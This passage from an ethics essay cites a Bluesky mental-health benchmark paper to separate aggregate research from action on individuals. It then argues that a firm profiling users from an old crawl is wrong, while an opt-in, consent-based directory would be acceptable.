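Researchers who work with real posts of this kind also distinguish between studying a group and acting on individuals. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) describes 8,346 posts, of which 2,180 carry a label for suicidal thoughts. The researchers intend the data for aggregate research and model testing, because posting publicly does not imply "consent for individual-level intervention".

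The argument fails for the firm whichever copy it uses. It would fail even if the old crawl held all 50,000 posts, because the harm comes mainly from the profiles, and the crawl has none. The verdict would change if members chose to be listed. Some patients with a rare illness might want a directory that helps others with the same illness find them. If the firm listed only members who had asked to join, showed their profiles only to people they had agreed to, and deleted a profile on request, it could use those members' posts without appealing to the crawl.
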